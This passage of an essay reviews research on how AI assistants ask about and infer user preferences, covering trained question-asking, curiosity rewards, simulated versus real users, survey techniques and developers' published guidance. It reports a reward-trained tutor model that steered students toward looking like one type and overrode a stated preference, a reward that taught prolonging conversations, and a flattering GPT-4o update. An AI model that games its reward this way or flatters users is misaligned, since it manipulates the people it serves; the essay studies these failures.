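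About 40 people tried each version of the system and then chose between real newspaper articles in 15 pairs. OPEN predicted their choices better than GPT-4 did when GPT-4 handled both the questions and the predictions alone. OPEN's statistical model also made better use of the same answers than GPT-4 did, which suggests that GPT-4 was weak at tracking preferences as well as at asking about them. One participant who got GPT-4's open-ended questions said that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'". Both studies used a version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how well current models ask questions. OPEN's formula also assumes that a reader's choice depends only on the articles' features, so it has no term for a habit such as always taking the first option.

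### Training assistants to ask

Later researchers trained models to ask better questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues started with complete descriptions of people's taste in films and removed one detail at a time, from the most specific to the most general. For each missing detail, a large model wrote a question whose answer would recover it. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Gemma 7B, to ask that question when given the incomplete description. It learned to begin with broad topics such as genre and move on to directors and special effects.

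After up to ten questions, the researchers compared the model's description with the original. The overlap in wording rose from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, two standard measures. However, the answers came from another language model, which looked them up in the original description and said it didn't know when they weren't there. A person asked about lighting in films might instead produce a preference on the spot. The original descriptions were also a language model's summaries of people's film ratings, so a perfect score would mean recovering those summaries.

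Training a model to imitate examples of good questions doesn't always help. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), training on synthetic conversations lowered GPT-4o's score on a writing task from 0.51 to 0.47 and Qwen 2.5's from 0.50 to 0.46. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its questions, raised Qwen's score to 0.65.

Pranav M R and colleagues also used reinforcement learning. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and earned a reward equal to the share of hidden details in its final version. When it could ask as many questions as there were hidden details, it recovered 27.7% of them before training and 78.2% after. Without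 asking any questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses.

Training also made the assistant's questions 22 to 37 words longer, and they got longer answers. A long question may contain several, so limiting the number of questions may not limit the effort of answering them. In the tests where the assistant decided when to stop, training raised recovery by 45 to 58 percentage points. Adjusting for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final descriptions reduced this gain to 6 to 17 points. The adjustment is probably too strong, since a good question calls for a fuller answer, but much of the improvement evidently came with longer conversations. The assistant also tended to stop asking questions while details were still missing.

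The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people in 456 sessions. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar picture, and answered questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, people got significantly closer matches in less time and with fewer questions. This is the best evidence so far that skill at asking simulated users carries over to real ones. But the participants had the photograph in front of them, so they knew exactly what they were supposed to want, and they had no reason to be polite about it. The student may not know how many free evenings they need.

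#### Rewarding curiosity

A model can also learn to find out about the user as a goal in itself. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) describes a teaching assistant that talks to simulated students, each of whom prefers either lectures or hands-on activities. After every turn, a second model estimates the probability that the student has each preference. The teacher earns extra reward when the estimate for the student's true preference, *u\**, goes up:

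*extra reward = P(u\* after this turn) − P(u\* before this turn)*

The table shows how often a language model favoured the curious teacher's conversations over those of a teacher trained without the extra reward.

| What earned the extra reward | Better personalized | Better conversation overall |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the probability | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Increase in the logarithm of the probability | 74% | 57.5% |
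| The probability itself, every turn | 63% | 40.5% |

The third version taught the model to prolong conversations, because once the estimate had reached, say, 90%, every further turn received the same reward again. A reward for increases in the estimate is given only once for the same rise. The first version shows that finding out about a student can also interfere with teaching them.

Another version rewarded the teacher when the second model became more certain, whether or not it was right. This teacher did best of all with students who preferred hands-on activities and worst with the others. The researchers think it was steering conversations so that every student would look like the hands-on type. In one example, the student said they preferred learning through stories, and the teacher insisted on activities anyway.

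That failure matters because rewarding accuracy requires knowing the student's true preference, which is possible only because the students are simulated. With real users, a developer could easily measure certainty instead, and would risk training an assistant that makes users look predictable. However, the experiment had only two types of student, and the teacher trained without any extra reward behaved similarly, because its main reward also ignored individual students' preferences.

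### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users are convenient because the researcher knows what they want, but they may teach an assistant to expect the wrong kind of answer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with real people by having 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. All of them dealt with the same customer service agent.

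When simulating customers, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. It expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once. When something went wrong, they tended to try another approach politely, while people were more likely to complain. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

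The simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale's length for human-likeness and 18% for overall quality. An assistant trained on such ratings would have little chance to learn what a dissatisfied user sounds like.

More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour did no better. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini about the differences they had found and asked it to behave accordingly, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The human customers were also paid to play a role, and people who have actually lost the price of a flight are probably less patient, so the real gap may be larger or smaller.

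The problem extends beyond customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which simulated users are predictable, cooperative and tidy writers. In the GATE study, simulated people were good substitutes for real ones on articles and email addresses but not on the moral questions.

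Cooperation is probably the most misleading of these traits for an assistant learning to ask questions. The simulated users in the training experiments looked up their preference and reported it. None said yes to avoid an argument, or "no preference" because they were tired of being asked. Training an assistant only on such users would not teach it that the permission question in the first example is bad.

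### Priorities, choices, edits and later ratings

People can quickly answer questions about their abstract priorities, but their answers are hard to use. Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the ten features by importance and found that these rankings predicted their choices of articles poorly, while the weights OPEN had learned from their choices did better. A ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than another, so if a reader puts science first, politics second and sport third, we still can't tell whether they would prefer an article about science to one about politics and sport. Similarly, the PRISM participants' specific requests about length were a better guide to their ratings than their general priorities were.

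A choice between two concrete answers forces the user to make the trade-off. It's also easier to answer honestly than a request for permission, because neither option is the polite one. But the options have to differ in the feature the assistant wants to learn about and in as little else as possible. If the short plan is also friendlier, the assistant can't tell which quality the student liked. The assistant should also vary the order of the options, because the people comparing stockings often chose the pair on the right.

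Edits to a draft are less likely than praise to be mere politeness. A student who deletes the Friday evening session from a draft timetable has made some effort to get the evening free, and the edit shows exactly what was wrong. But people start from what the assistant gave them and stop when the result is good enough, so someone who cuts an 800-word draft to 600 words might have liked 300 best. An assistant that treats the edited version as the user's ideal will learn a preference partly shaped by its own draft. An unedited draft is even more ambiguous, as is any answer the user accepts unchanged.

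To reduce this problem, the assistant could occasionally start from a different draft. If the same user cuts an 800-word draft to 600 words but expands a 200-word draft to 350, they probably prefer a length between 350 and 600 words, which couldn't be inferred from either edit alone.

Ratings given after the user has acted on an answer can draw on results they didn't have at first. The student can initially judge only whether the timetable looks sensible, but three weeks later they know whether they followed it. Handa and colleagues found some direct evidence that the timing matters. Participants who answered GPT-4's choice questions at first felt that the questions had covered their preferences well, but their ratings of the same questions dropped significantly after they saw the real articles they had to choose between. The later ratings were more accurate, since GPT-4's questions had not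 led to better predictions.

This was a delay of minutes, and people were rating the questions rather than an answer they had relied on. After a longer delay, the student may credit the plan for an easy exam or blame it for a hard one, and a student with a strong confirmation bias will misjudge the plan however long the assistant waits. Many users will also never reply. Suppose the plan helped half of all students, and 30% of those it helped answered a follow-up question, compared with 10% of the rest. Then 75% of the replies would be favourable. To avoid this bias, the assistant would need to ask a random sample of users and try hard to get answers from all of them.

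### Survey methods for embarrassing answers

Survey researchers have several remedies for social desirability bias, and the simplest is to ask indirectly. A developer can ask users whether they think other people like praise from an assistant, rather than whether they like it themselves. Some respondents will project their own feelings onto others and so reveal them. Others will report what they believe about other people, and the answers alone don't distinguish the two groups.

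A list experiment estimates how many people agree with a sensitive statement without asking anyone whether they agree with it. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many apply to them, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus "I like it when the assistant praises me". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, the difference of 0.4 means that about 40% of people agree with the extra statement.

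The economist Dražen Prelec proposed a method in 2004 that rewards honesty directly, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. The main part of the score for an answer is:

*score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)*

The average is a geometric mean, and respondents also earn points for accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of users say they like praise, when the average prediction was 15%. Their answer scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69. The other 70% say they don't, and if the average prediction for that answer was 85%, it scores −0.19. The method works because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Someone who secretly likes praise should therefore expect that answer to be more common than predicted, and so to score well.

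Prelec proved that under his method, honesty is a respondent's best strategy if everyone else is honest too. The proof assumes a large group of respondents who start from shared assumptions and reason by Bayes' rule. Real respondents would have to take much of this reasoning on trust. The method suits paid raters better than ordinary users, because it needs a reward and many people answering the same question. It also can't correct the answers of people who are sincerely mistaken about what they like.

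Randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people by adding chance to their answers. In a common version, each respondent tosses a coin in private. On heads they say yes, whatever the truth, and on tails they answer honestly. If the true rate is *p*:

*P(yes) = 0.5 + 0.5p*

In a randomized response survey, each user privately flips a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 80% say yes, an estimated 60% of users would truthfully answer yes. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes came from the coin, so a user can say yes to "Have you ever rated an answer highly because it flattered you?" without admitting anything.

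The coin makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The method also depends on people following the instructions. If one in ten of those who toss heads won't say yes, the share of yes answers drops to 75% and the estimate to 50%. Nor does the method correct for acquiescence, since people who agree with everything will say yes on tails too.

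The result is a rate for the group, which a developer could use in training. For example, if raters in one dataset reward flattery more often than those in another, the developer could trust the first dataset less. The method is of little use for personalization, because a yes raises the probability that this user has rewarded flattery only from 60% to 75%. The assistant could learn more by asking repeatedly, with a new toss each time, because someone whose honest answer is no would say yes ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. But the user would then lose the protection that was supposed to make them honest.

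### Showing users their profile

An assistant can also show users what it has inferred and let them correct it. This is the most direct test of a user profile, and it catches errors that are obvious to the user, such as being listed as vegetarian after asking for one vegetarian recipe for a guest. It works less well for traits that users are unsure about or don't care enough to dispute.

Suppose 60% of the lines in a profile are right, and users confirm 95% of the right ones but also half of the wrong ones, because they sound plausible or because objecting seems fussy. A confirmed line is then right 74% of the time, up from 60%. But if the assistant marks these lines as "confirmed by the user" and never questions them again, it will keep the quarter that are wrong. Users who go along with whatever the assistant proposes are the most likely both to have wrong lines in their profiles and to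 confirm them.

People readily accept descriptions of themselves. In a 1949 demonstration, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and then gave them all the same assessment, presented as if it were individual. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Users would probably rate a profile line such as "Values clear explanations but dislikes unnecessary detail" just as highly. PRISM-X participants mostly agreed that their old statements still fitted them, but then often edited them, which suggests that inviting people to edit a description finds more problems than asking whether they agree with it.

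A better test would give the user something to reject. The assistant could show two versions of a line, such as "prefers a full timetable" and "prefers to keep some evenings free", and ask which is closer. It could also mix in a few lines from another user's profile. If the user confirms those too, their other confirmations are weak evidence. Adding false lines without warning would be a small deception, so the assistant should say beforehand that some lines are wrong.

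Showing the student the evidence for each inference would also help. If they saw "likes detailed timetables" next to the message it came from, "Great, thanks!", they could see that the assistant had mistaken politeness for a preference. The system would have to link each inference to the messages behind it. This won't help a student who has sincerely adopted a preference that the assistant encouraged.

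### The developers' written guidance

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should interpret what users want. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to consider the intent behind a request as well as its wording. When something is unclear, the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, which is an informal version of the value-of-information calculation. The Model Spec also prohibits sycophancy. The assistant may acknowledge why a user holds a view but should not change its own position just to agree, and the facts in its answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question.

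Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes a user's immediate request from the goal behind it and from standards the user wouldn't think to mention. It says Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, ask when they are genuinely ambiguous, and avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. Claude should not flatter users or try to get them to use it more, and it should encourage reliance only where the person would endorse it on reflection. What a person would endorse on reflection is close to a held preference, and is just as hard to observe.

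Such documents describe what the companies intend, but training can still make a model do the opposite. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Outsiders can check some of the rules more easily than others. For example, they can ask the same question in several tones and see whether the facts in the answer change. To find out whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on an assistant, someone has to ask them, preferably after they have had time to see how the advice turned out.
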